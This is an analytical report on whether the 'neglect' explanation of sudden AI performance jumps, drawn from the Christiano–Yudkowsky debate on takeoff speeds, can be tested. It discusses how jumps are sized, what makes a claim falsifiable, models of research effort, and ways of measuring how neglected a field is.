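# Whether the neglect explanation of AI performance jumps can be falsified

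## What does the neglect explanation claim?

AI systems sometimes improve at a task in one large step rather than many small ones. According to the neglect explanation, this happens because hardly anyone has worked on the task before, so the first serious team to try makes gains in a year or two that a busier field would have spread over many years. The idea comes from a longer argument about how abruptly very powerful AI will arrive. Critics have raised the obvious objection that, once a field has jumped, people can nearly always find some sense in which too few had been working in it.

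Go is the usual example. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat one of the strongest players in the world, and no earlier program had come close to that level. The neglect explanation is that a rich company had put a team on a problem that a few programmers had been working on more or less alone. If that is right, jumps should come mainly where nobody has been trying very hard. The alternative is that AI can jump with little warning in the earlier record, in which case jumps could come anywhere, including in the abilities that matter most.

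### Where the explanation comes from

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the explanation while arguing against a fast takeoff, a transition to very powerful AI so abrupt that weaker systems have not transformed the world first. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds such a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already changes the world a great deal.

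Christiano proposed a test for the disagreement. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling is complete. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the dispute, output now doubles roughly every 25 years, and Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

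Christiano's main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript that opens with Yudkowsky answering the essay passage by passage. He expects growth to stay around 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent system abruptly ends the world. Christiano had asked believers in fast takeoff for historical examples of sudden breakthroughs, and Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo, fission weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

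The neglect explanation is a reply to examples of this sort, and it threatens to weaken them as evidence for fast takeoff. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff would have given a jump at Go a 50 per cent chance. If a gradualist who expects smooth progress everywhere would have given it 5 per cent, the jump favours fast takeoff by ten to one. But a gradualist who expects jumps wherever little effort has gone in, and who counts Go as such a place, might have given it 40 per cent, in which case the jump favours fast takeoff by only five to four. (These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter.) Discounting the evidence this way is fair if the gradualist would have said 40 per cent before the match, but not if he arrived at that figure by looking at the result.

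The passage in the 2018 essay closest to the neglect explanation concerns chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous change in power. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for making technology, and that in human engineering too "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". This is close to saying that a quantity nobody is trying to improve can rise sharply when somebody starts trying. He also predicted that people would see artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) coming and would invest heavily in it.

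The rule about spending and its application to Go come from exchanges in September 2021. Yudkowsky first stated the argument, as a guess at what Christiano would say: Go progress was sharp because DeepMind spent heavily on it, and nothing similar can happen with AGI because by then everyone will already be spending what they can afford. Christiano accepted this and split it into two separate predictions. One was that things on which people have spent little are easier to improve, and the other was that people will spend enormous sums on all the technologies relevant to powerful AI. He used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when a field's best system used to come from an individual programmer and now comes from a large laboratory, and added that a field can move past that condition without anyone investing trillions. Six days later, in a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra,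 a forecaster of AI progress, Christiano attributed the rapid gains at Go to "extremely little investment" in playing it.

The explanation of Go came five years after the match, so its fit with Go shows no foresight. Christiano made a similar point. He expected that progress at Go would look unremarkable if measured properly. Because he did not know the details, he considered this partly a prediction, but enough of a retrodiction that he should not get much credit for it.

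### How large is a jump?

A jump, in what follows, is progress in one step far above what the past trend predicted. The usual unit is years of progress at the earlier rate, and it comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies that uses the word "discontinuity" for the same thing. To get the size of a jump, divide the gain by the earlier rate of progress and subtract the time that actually passed:

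size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In the survey's own example, the last recorded value, from five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development now reaches 800 units. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. The researchers called a jump robust only if they judged, by eye, that the earlier trend was well enough formed for the new point to be a clear departure from it.

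The number depends heavily on choices the researcher makes. One is the shape of the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none of more than 10 years when compared with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than any exponential. Another choice is what to measure. Nuclear weapons were a jump of some 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but the weak evidence available does not clearly show any progress in explosive power per dollar.

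The formula also makes the size of a jump depend on how fast the field was advancing beforehand. At 2 units a year, the step from 600 to 800 units in five years is a jump of 95 years. If the field had been advancing at 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be 10 years of progress and the jump would be 5 years, too small for AI Impacts to record. If neglected fields advance slowly because few people work in them, equal improvements will count as bigger jumps there than in busy fields. Part of any link between neglect and jumps may therefore come from the unit of measurement, so anyone testing for such a link has to look at the size of the improvement as well as the number of years.

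### Three claims under one name

People who invoke neglect may be asserting any of three things:

1. **The case claim:** this particular jump happened because little effort had gone into the task.
2. **The rate claim:** jumps are rarer where more effort goes in.
3. **The AI forecast:** AI now attracts so much effort that its progress will be smooth.

Effort here means researchers, money, compute and engineering. Christiano holds versions of all three claims, so they are easy to confuse, but different observations are relevant to each.

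The case claim requires that effort was low before the jump and that the low effort is why the jump was so large. Records of several well-staffed teams working steadily for years would count against the first requirement. To test the second, Christiano suggested measuring how fast strength at Go, in Elo points, rises with time or with spending on research. (Elo is a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them.) If DeepMind's spending explains the jump, the jump should look ordinary when strength is plotted against spending, even if it looks extraordinary when plotted against time. If it looks extraordinary on both graphs, something other than money contributed, perhaps a new idea. That would count against the case claim without refuting it, since a cheap idea may go unused for years precisely because so few people are looking.

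The rate claim is about how often jumps happen, so no single episode can settle it. Testing it means measuring effort the same way in many fields before anyone knows which ones jumped, then counting the jumps. If crowded fields jump as often as neglected ones, that is evidence against the claim. The claim does allow an occasional jump in a crowded field. Christiano said that in an industry investing hundreds of billions, it is hard for anyone to pull ahead, "though could still happen".

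The AI forecast takes the rate claim and adds that AI is a crowded field and will remain one until very powerful systems exist. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to grow to something more like trillions. A leap in a heavily funded part of AI would count against his forecast. In a later conversation with Christiano, in November 2021, Yudkowsky suggested a possible example, EfficientZero, a system reported to learn Atari video games from very little play. He said that the report, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI, in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. He was treating the forecast as something an experimental result could count against, whether or not this example was a good one.

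The forecast can also fail even if the rate claim holds. Money might arrive too suddenly. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion of AI research in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Money might also go to the wrong research. Yudkowsky worried that somebody could spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anybody else had spent $100 million on it, while the rest of the industry's money went into neighbouring work. He compared this with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, set against everything the world was then spending on machines for travel. Christiano answered that machine learning techniques are too similar for one to be crucial to AGI and useless for everything else. Counting past jumps will not resolve this disagreement, because it is about the technology.

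### In what sense could evidence falsify them?

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability famous, counted a theory as falsifiable only if some possible observation would contradict it outright. By this standard, "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would contradict it, but "Somewhere there is a black swan" is not, because nobody can ever finish looking.

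Claims about probability fail this strict test. A hundred heads in a row would be astonishing, but it would not contradict the claim that a coin lands heads half the time. To deal with this, Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. The rate claim is about probabilities, and so is the AI forecast as Christiano holds it, since he leaves a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Requiring strict falsification would rule out both, along with most of medicine and economics.

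A looser sense suits them better, in which a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would make it less likely. An observation does that when it is more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Suppose that a crowded field has a 1 per cent chance of a jump in a given decade on the rate claim, and a 10 per cent chance, the same as any other field, on the rival view. Suppose also that we observe twenty independent crowded fields for a decade. If none of them jumps, the result favours the rate claim by nearly seven to one. Exactly one jump would favour the rival by only about 1.6 to one, but three would favour it by almost two hundred to one. These percentages too are invented, but they show why a single jump is only weak evidence against a claim of this kind, while a few can be strong evidence against it.

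The same reasoning limits what a defender can count as support. Someone's confidence in a claim today has to equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. If smooth progress in crowded fields would raise her confidence in the rate claim, a jump in one of them has to lower it. Christiano made a related demand of Yudkowsky, that anyone who wants to say events proved him right has "got to be able to say something in advance". The same demand applies to the neglect explanation. If a defender decides only after each jump that the field was neglected, no jump will ever count as one in a crowded field. A count of zero is then certain whether the rate claim or its rival is true, so it favours neither.

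## Why would more effort make progress smoother?

The rate claim, that jumps are rarer where more effort goes in, needs a mechanism. More researchers should make a field advance faster, but not obviously more evenly. If progress depends on rare breakthroughs, a hundred times as many researchers might produce a hundred times as many breakthroughs. Christiano and people who share his view have given several reasons to expect smoothness, and each depends on different facts about the field.

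### Easy gains, averaging and early warning

In a crowded field, somebody tries each promising idea soon after it becomes practical, so the gains come one at a time. Ideas can go untried for years when few people are working on a problem, and a newcomer can then make several easy improvements at once.

EfficientZero, the Atari-playing system that Yudkowsky raised against Christiano, is a small example. Christiano said in Christiano and Yudkowsky that it combined two existing methods, an academic group's good way of predicting what would happen next in a game and DeepMind's good way of planning ahead. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, remembered people talking about the key idea in about 2018. Christiano thought that DeepMind had not cared much about learning from little play, and that the academics had not wanted the trouble of rebuilding DeepMind's planning software.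 The gain was modest, about fourfold by the writer Gwern's estimate, and Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years would be ordinary for software.

More effort would also make progress smoother through averaging. A crowded field makes more separate improvements in a year, and the total of many small gains varies proportionally less than any one of them. One commenter on the transcript added that even someone with a unique insight has to work through a lot of fiddly detail before it is useful, so performance depends on many pieces of luck rather than one. Yudkowsky accepts that averaging happens. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew because it adds up more little things than almost anything else. But he took this as a reason to expect AI to have little effect on world output until it can bypass the rest of the economy altogether.

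Christiano's remaining reason concerns new methods, which he thinks usually start out worse than the old ones and need work to catch up. In a small field nobody notices a new method until it takes the lead, but in a big field people notice it well before then and invest a significant fraction of what the old method receives. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

Suppose an old method improves by 10 per cent a year, and a new one starts at a quarter of its performance and doubles every year. The new method takes the lead after about two years and four months, and anyone measuring both can predict this. On a graph of the best available performance, the line gets steeper at that point but does not jump. If a company instead develops the new method in secret and reveals it after five years, it will be about five times as good as the old one, a gain that would have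 taken nearly 17 years at the old rate. Christiano accepted that big private projects can make progress look sudden in this way, perhaps by putting in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, but he thought this was becoming less common.

This argument assumes that investors move early. Another commenter replied that if a new method starts out worse, fewer people will invest in it, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once investment arrives. The argument also assumes that a worse version is possible. Christiano conceded that some technologies might be far better than their predecessors as soon as they are possible, for example if they have a huge fixed cost that nobody can avoid by building something smaller, but he thought such cases were rare.

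### Innovation and industry

Yudkowsky suggested that part of the dispute was whether AGI would be more like an innovation or more like a performance figure for a whole large industry. Christiano accepted the contrast but argued that innovations start small and become more like industries as they grow. The Wright brothers' aeroplane became more like an industry as it improved, and it had to get much better before it was important. He thought this was closely connected with why so few people had been working on it.

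If Christiano is right, big jumps in a technology should seldom have big consequences. A technology can improve suddenly while it is a curiosity, but by the time it matters to the world economy, thousands of people are working on it and no single step is large compared with the whole. In 2021 he already saw deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as "an absolutely stereotypical industry". He thought some parts of it were more crowded than others, and ranked learning Atari from very little play far below language modelling, which he put at 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than semiconductors. He expected anything close to very powerful AI to be much more crowded than language modelling was then.

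Yudkowsky doubted that every important technology passes through a useful early stage. He said that somebody with 95 per cent of the technology for building a self-replicating organism would not get even 10 per cent of the impact. If AGI is like that, investors may notice little before it works, and a large industry could grow around weaker systems without making the last step to AGI smoother.

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for Christiano. He called them the outer limit of what looked plausible to him, but pointed out that the country that built them accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. The project took years and, by his estimate, cost tens of billions of dollars. The researcher Carl Shulman argued similarly in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that the biggest spender made the leap, and that the big gains in military power per dollar came with the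 hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. This supports Christiano's view of who is likely to make a jump, since small outsiders did not build the bomb, but it helps him less on whether jumps happen, because a rich country with a large weapons industry did produce one.

### Untried ideas and effort surges

Neglect can lead to a jump in two ways. A neglected field may have untried ideas that any competent newcomer can use. It may also be so small that one organisation can multiply the total effort many times over, in an effort surge. When Christiano listed what would make a big gain at Atari more or less likely, he included both how many people had worked on earlier projects and how many were working on the new one. Both routes may have contributed to the jump in Go, since he pointed out that there had been a lack of earlier investment and that even the prototype of AlphaGo took much more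 engineering than any previous attempt.

On the surge route, a larger jump requires a larger surge in effort. If progress is proportional to effort, a laboratory that raises a field's effort elevenfold for a year will achieve eleven years of progress in that year. By the formula in the previous section, that is a jump of ten years, just large enough for AI Impacts to count. But researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, the same jump requires a 121-fold surge. Under the same assumption, a team that works privately for two years and then publishes everything at once needs only about a 36-fold surge, because two years of faster progress appear in one step.

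Even a square-root formula may overstate how much a sudden surge of researchers speeds up progress. In *economics of ai*, a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, one speaker objects that such a formula lets progress become as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. He gives the example of engineers trying to speed up an assembly line, who can improve only so much in five minutes, however many of them arrive. A surge can therefore explain a jump only if it was big enough and lasted long enough for the extra people to be useful.

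The gain from a stock of untried ideas isn't tied to spending in this way. Two graduate students might find the right combination in a month, and the jump could be as large as the backlog allows. If the newcomer was using up a backlog, progress should also slow once the backlog is gone, even if spending stays high. If the extra effort itself was driving progress, the field should keep advancing quickly for as long as the effort lasts, apart from the usual diminishing returns.

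More funding makes a sudden surge in effort harder, but it is less reliable at removing untried ideas, and this difference matters a great deal for the AI forecast. To multiply its effort elevenfold, a field that spends $1 million a year needs another $10 million, while a field that spends $100 billion needs another $1 trillion. Ideas can stay untried even in a well-funded field, because the money can pay for a thousand people to try the same thing. Yudkowsky pictured machine translation this way in 2021. He said there might be 300 programmers working on it worldwide, but most of them were applying existing techniques to new languages or making tiny changes to beat the previous record by 1.2 per cent. If that is common, headcount will overstate how thoroughly a field has searched for ideas.

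### A model with two parameters

The commenter who stressed the fiddly details also proposed a simple model in which the jumpiness of a field depends on the lumpiness of the available discoveries, meaning how unequal they are in size, and on the total effort that goes into finding them. If lumpiness stays the same, more people make progress smoother, so AI progress would be more continuous in a world of a trillion people. But the commenter left open whether AI progress will be smooth, because the discoveries might be lumpy enough to make it abrupt even if the world invests tens of trillions of dollars.

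The model included no numbers, but suppose that a field makes four equal improvements a year, each accounting for 25 per cent of the year's progress. If a hundred times as much effort produces 400 improvements of the same size, the largest step's share falls to 0.25 per cent, which is too small to see on a graph of the year's progress.

Now suppose the sizes follow a power law with exponent 1.5, so that improvements at least twice as large are about 2.8 times rarer (2 to the power 1.5). Most improvements are then small, but a few are enormous. With 400 draws instead of four, the typical size of the largest improvement grows by a factor of about 22 (100 to the power 2/3), while the total grows by a factor of about 100. The largest improvement's share of the total therefore falls only by a factor of about 4.6 (100 to the power 1/3). These factors are exact only for large numbers of draws, but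 they are close here. The largest improvement averages a little under half of the year's progress with four draws and about a tenth with 400.

The same assumptions show how often large jumps should happen. Because the field is now advancing a hundred times as fast, an improvement has to be a hundred times as large to count as a ten-year jump. Improvements that large are 1,000 times rarer (100 to the power 1.5), but the field makes a hundred times as many attempts, so ten-year jumps become ten times rarer overall. If the power law applies from some smallest size upwards, the chance of such a jump in a given decade falls from about 3 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. For an exponent α greater than 1, and n times as many improvements:

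largest step's share is multiplied by n^(1/α − 1)

frequency of jumps of a given size in years is multiplied by n^(1 − α)

The size of the effect depends on the exponent α, which is lower when discoveries are lumpier. A hundredfold increase in the number of improvements makes ten-year jumps 10,000 times rarer if α is 3, but only about 1.6 times rarer if α is 1.1. Diminishing returns weaken the effect further. If a hundred times the effort produces only ten times as many improvements, an α of 1.5 makes jumps about three times rarer instead of ten.

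The rate claim therefore holds throughout this range, but the AI forecast depends on α as well. A forecaster who knows that AI is a hundred times as crowded as some earlier field but doesn't know α can't tell whether jumps in AI will be negligible or almost as common as before. The model also assumes that more effort means more draws from an unchanged set of possibilities. It leaves out the early use of easy ideas and the advance warning from new methods, both of which could make a real crowded field smoother than the model predicts.

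### Does effort cause the smoothness?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted in the same comment thread that progress looks smoother when you average over a broad field. But she thought that the impact of discoveries follows a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which a few are vastly larger than the rest, so averaging would still leave a fair amount of jumpiness. In the terms of the model, she expects a low α. (She also objected that predictions from neglect depend on where you draw the field boundary.)

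Her more fundamental objection was that the causation may run the other way. If a field offers many small improvements that are worth money, many people will work in it, because the work pays and they do not have to be extremely intelligent to contribute. If it offers only a few large improvements, few people will be able to contribute. Progress would then be smoother in crowded fields than in neglected ones even if adding people did not make it smoother. Kosoy concluded that a large AI workforce is evidence of the kind of progress AI is making now, but not strong evidence against sharp changes later.

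This leaves the rate claim true about which fields jump, but it undermines Christiano's use of it. Even if researchers found ten times as many jumps in neglected fields as in crowded ones, it would not follow, on Kosoy's account, that heavily funding a field that progresses in jumps makes its progress smooth. Nor would the money that AI attracts today, while progress comes in small steps, guarantee that the next important discovery will be small.

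Kosoy distinguished qualitatively new ideas from incremental improvements to existing technology. She did not expect most new ideas to cause a leap in performance, because the first working version is often only slightly better than the best existing system. But she thought progress is faster afterwards, so a trend fitted to the years before the idea will badly underestimate performance in the years after it. She expected this to be more of a problem in software, where less work separates an idea from a usable product.

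Christiano answered the point about new ideas but not the one about causation. He said her picture was broadly compatible with his, since he too expects new technologies that did not grow out of old ones. They differed over how much warning there would be. Because new methods usually start out worse than the old ones, he expected outsiders to have plenty of data before the new methods overtook them. He added that her argument would apply equally to rockets, solar panels and semiconductors, so if it were right, abrupt and unpredictable progress should be common in their history, but it looked rare to him.

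That reply has some force against the idea that jumps are common everywhere, but none against reverse causation, which also predicts that large, well-funded industries will have smooth histories. Kosoy thought that a few years' warning would not make powerful AI predictable long in advance. She expected the next year of AI progress to be fairly predictable, but would not have been very surprised by a new technology within the next decade. Christiano similarly thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but rather unlikely to within five.

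To find out the direction of causation, researchers would need cases where effort changed for reasons unrelated to the discoveries available, such as a war, a donor's personal interest or a general cut in government research budgets. If effort smooths progress, jumps should become rarer in a field after effort rises and more common after it falls. If Kosoy is right, their frequency should hardly change. Researchers would have to exclude the first few years after a rise, because a surge in effort can itself cause a jump.

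Researchers could also compare the sizes of individual improvements in different fields before any of them became crowded. Kosoy's account implies that the fields that later became crowded already offered many small improvements, while those that stayed small offered a few large ones. If progress was equally uneven in both kinds of field at first and became smoother only in the crowded ones, that would favour Christiano's account. Later records are less useful because researchers competing for credit may publish the same advance in smaller pieces.

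Either comparison needs a lot of data. With an exponent of 1.5, doubling the number of improvements only lowers the chance of a ten-year jump from about 3 per cent a decade to about 2.2 per cent. Researchers would have to follow several thousand fields for a decade before and after the change to detect that reliably. A hundredfold difference could be detected in a few hundred fields, but outside events seldom multiply a field's effort a hundredfold, and fields that differ that much in size probably differ in lumpiness too.

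## How can neglect be measured?

Effort has no natural unit, but researchers can measure it by the number of people working on a task, the money spent, the computing power used, or the engineering that goes into building one strong system. These measures often give different results, so calling a field neglected means little without a stated measure and threshold. In this report, a field is neglected if the effort spent on it is below the stated threshold on the stated measure, and crowded if it is above.

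### Headcount

The simplest measure is the number of people working in a field. For academic fields, this usually comes from databases of papers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to measure how research effort turns into progress. It uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to count everyone who had published on each of four kinds of software.

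An author count gives the same weight to a professor who spends a career on a problem and a student who writes one paper about it, and it leaves out engineers who publish nothing. It therefore overstates the effort in academic fields and understates it in industrial ones. When a company overtakes a field of part-time academics, the count will tend to make the field look as if it was already crowded.

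Subject labels can also be too broad to measure neglect. One of the four fields was sample efficiency, which is how little experience a program needs to learn. For this field, Erdil and colleagues counted every author in reinforcement learning, the whole study of learning by trial and error. By their count, EfficientZero, the Atari-playing system, came from a crowded field, but a count of only the people who worked on learning from little play might have been very low.

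AI is also weakening the link between headcount and effort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Effort per engineer has surely not risen 45-fold, since more code is not the same as more progress, but a headcount would show no rise at all. The reported revenue per employee implies a staff of a little over 5,000, including salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

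### Money

Economists usually start from spending, which companies and governments have to record. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, turned research spending into a number of people:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ average wage of skilled workers

One way to count effective researchers is to divide a laboratory's annual spending by the average income of American men with a university degree. If a laboratory spends $30 million a year and that income is $150,000, it has 200 effective researchers, even if it employs only 120 people and spends the rest on equipment. Spending is divided by a wage because pay rises as an economy grows, so a budget that only keeps pace with pay buys no extra research. The method also gives less weight to less talented recruits if they earn less.

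They then divided the rate of progress by the number of effective researchers to get research productivity. Their best-known result concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971, a decline of about 6.8 per cent a year.

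The figure of 18 depends on whose spending is included. Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. For companies with other businesses, they weighted the budget by the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. When they applied this weighting to every company, the rise was only eightfold. When they counted Intel alone, it was 347-fold, because Intel accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971. Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in computer chess, where one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts from a lower base.

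Measuring neglect by spending leaves out unpaid work, so fields that rely on volunteers tend to look more neglected than they are. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is open source and anyone can contribute to it, so its payroll would be a poor measure of the work that goes into it. Spending can also exaggerate effort during a boom, when companies bid up the price of the same researchers and chips, so fashionable fields tend to look more crowded than they are.

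The method is also less suited to measuring neglect than it was to studying Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues wanted to know how fast effort had grown, and missing half of the spending in every year would not have changed the growth rate. But determining whether a field was neglected in 2014 requires knowing the level of effort that year, and missing half of it could put a crowded field below the threshold for neglect.

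### Compute

Compute can mean the arithmetic operations used to train a system, the chips a company uses, or the money spent on either. The data come from company accounts, technical reports and the power capacity of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.6 million, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

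Compute is arguably the kind of effort that matters most. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), a researcher at a large industrial laboratory attributed the pace of machine learning almost entirely to hardware and data. The researcher thought that people in the mid-1950s would have caught up within ten to twenty years if they had been given the hardware and data of 2017. On this view, a field with a thousand researchers but hardly any chips is still neglected in the way that matters most.

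Chess, however, shows that a field can use a lot of computing power and still have many ideas left to discover. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that a modern chess algorithm running on a single personal-computer processor from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat him, needed to examine 200 million positions a second.

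Published figures often cover only the final training run, the one that produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of these runs with everything that companies spent on compute for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Counting only final runs would thus have understated research spending on compute by a factor of between four and ten. (The gap in operations is probably smaller, because experiments leave chips idle more often.)

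A measure based on the compute used in the final training run can even show the wrong direction of change. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Counting all of a company's chips overstates its research effort, since many of them serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. At a wage of $150,000 a year, spending at that rate is equivalent to about 79,000 effective researchers, while the company has little more than 5,000 employees.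 Which figure better describes Anthropic's effort depends on whether a shortage of people or of chips is limiting its progress.

Comparisons across decades are even harder because computing has become so much cheaper. A fixed threshold in operations would classify nearly every field of the 1980s as neglected, however many people worked in it. A fair test has to adjust the threshold for the price of computing or compare fields only with others from the same period.

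### Industrial engineering

Christiano's account of Go relies mostly on a fourth kind of effort, the work of full-time engineers who build one system with good tools and a single goal. To measure this effort, a researcher could record the size of the largest full-time team on a task, how long that team has worked, and whether it has its own software and testing equipment. The evidence would come from author lists, job advertisements, code archives and interviews, which makes this the least standardised of the four measures.

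Fishtest, the shared system on which Stockfish's developers test changes, provides an example of a good record of effort. It logs how many tests finish each day, which Erdil and colleagues used as their measure of effort. Nobody could have adjusted these numbers to suit a later theory about which years were neglected. Stockfish also has a common goal and serious infrastructure but isn't a company, so anyone who looked only for corporate teams would miss it.

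A count of large teams also misses scattered work that somebody later combines, as happened with EfficientZero. Such a count usually overstates neglect, because most tasks have no full-time team until a company takes them on. By this measure, a company's first success or first failure at a task will nearly always follow a period of neglect. To learn anything from the successes, we would need to know how often companies put a serious team on a neglected task and got only ordinary progress.

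### How much progress does effort buy?

Even an accurate measure of effort explains a jump only if more effort would have produced enough extra progress. Economists describe this relationship with an equation from the growth theorist Charles Jones:

growth rate of performance = θ × effort^λ ÷ performance^β

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much faster a field advances when effort rises, and β describes how much harder further gains become as performance improves. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is 0, effort makes no difference to it.

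Erdil and colleagues fitted this equation to Stockfish's history between 2013 and 2024. They measured performance as software efficiency, meaning how little computing the program needs to reach a given strength, and effort as the daily number of tests on Fishtest. They estimated λ at about 0.39 and β at about 0.48, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31 per cent. Their data gave reasonable evidence that effort affects progress (p = 0.004), though they warned that a different model might overturn this finding.

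With λ at 0.39, a ten-year jump within one year takes about a 450-fold surge in effort, compared with 121-fold under the previous section's square-root rule, even before allowing for gains becoming harder. Within two standard errors of the estimate, the required surge ranges from about 80-fold to nearly 30,000-fold. So a defender of the neglect explanation needs to show more than that a company spent far more than anyone before it. They also need either a rough estimate of λ for the task or evidence of a stock of untried ideas that did not need a surge.

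Crude estimates of these returns can be badly wrong. A common shortcut estimates λ/β by dividing the growth rate of performance by the growth rate of effort, instead of using the full record. For Stockfish, the shortcut gives 55 ÷ 23, or about 2.4, while the full model gives 0.825. In other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. For linear programming, a standard kind of optimisation problem, their 90 per cent interval for the same ratio is about 0.2 to 3.1.

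Their analysis of the whole American economy is more discouraging because it could not rule out a λ of 0. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily after 1948 that 67 years of data carried about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would have. A measure of effort that fails to predict the pace of progress in ordinary years is a poor explanation of a jump, and a defender of the neglect explanation could test the measure on ordinary years first.

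Stockfish's efficiency rose abruptly in 2020, when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model only to earlier data, the resulting distribution of progress was close to a bell curve, in which leaps of that size practically never happen. Fishtest could show how many tests the developers had run, but not how many promising kinds of program they had left untried. Headcount, money and compute are limited in the same way. They can also detect a surge in effort, but they don't directly measure a backlog of ideas.

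### One field, four answers

In an invented field, researchers write programs to read medieval handwriting. In the past year 400 people published on this, but they spent an average of a tenth of their working time on it. The field spends $6 million a year, equivalent to 40 effective researchers at $150,000 each. Its groups use 20,000 chip-hours of computing in total, and its largest full-time team has two engineers.

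A company then assigns ten engineers to the problem for a year and rents a million chip-hours at $2 each, adding $3.5 million to the field's spending. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but suppose everybody agreed on them before the company started work.

| Measure | Before | Crowded above | Status before | With the company | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 200 | Crowded | 410 | 1.03-fold |
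| Effective researchers | 40 | 30 | Crowded | 63 | 1.6-fold |
| Chip-hours a year | 20,000 | 500,000 | Neglected | 1,020,000 | 51-fold |
| Largest full-time team | 2 | 8 | Neglected | 10 | 5-fold |

Suppose the company's program is ten years ahead of the old trend. If progress were proportional to headcount, the company's arrival should have produced a jump of about nine days. The jump would be seven months if progress were proportional to money, four years if it were proportional to the size of the largest team, and 50 years if it were proportional to compute. Only compute would explain the full ten years. But with the diminishing returns found in Stockfish, even the 51-fold rise in compute would produce a jump of less than four years.

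A critic can thus say that performance jumped even though the field was crowded, while a defender can reply that nobody had applied serious computing power to it. Earlier results might show which of them is right. If groups with more chips had regularly built better programs, the field probably lacked compute. But if the best programs had come from groups with ordinary computers and better ideas, the company probably brought an idea as well. A defender who had checked this beforehand could have named compute as the relevant measure and predicted a jump when somebody bought more of it.

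### Neglected compared with what?

The thresholds in the table were absolute, which makes them easy to state in advance and hard to dispute later, but they don't account for differences between tasks. Fifty full-time researchers might try all the obvious ideas for a board game but only a small fraction of those for nuclear fusion.

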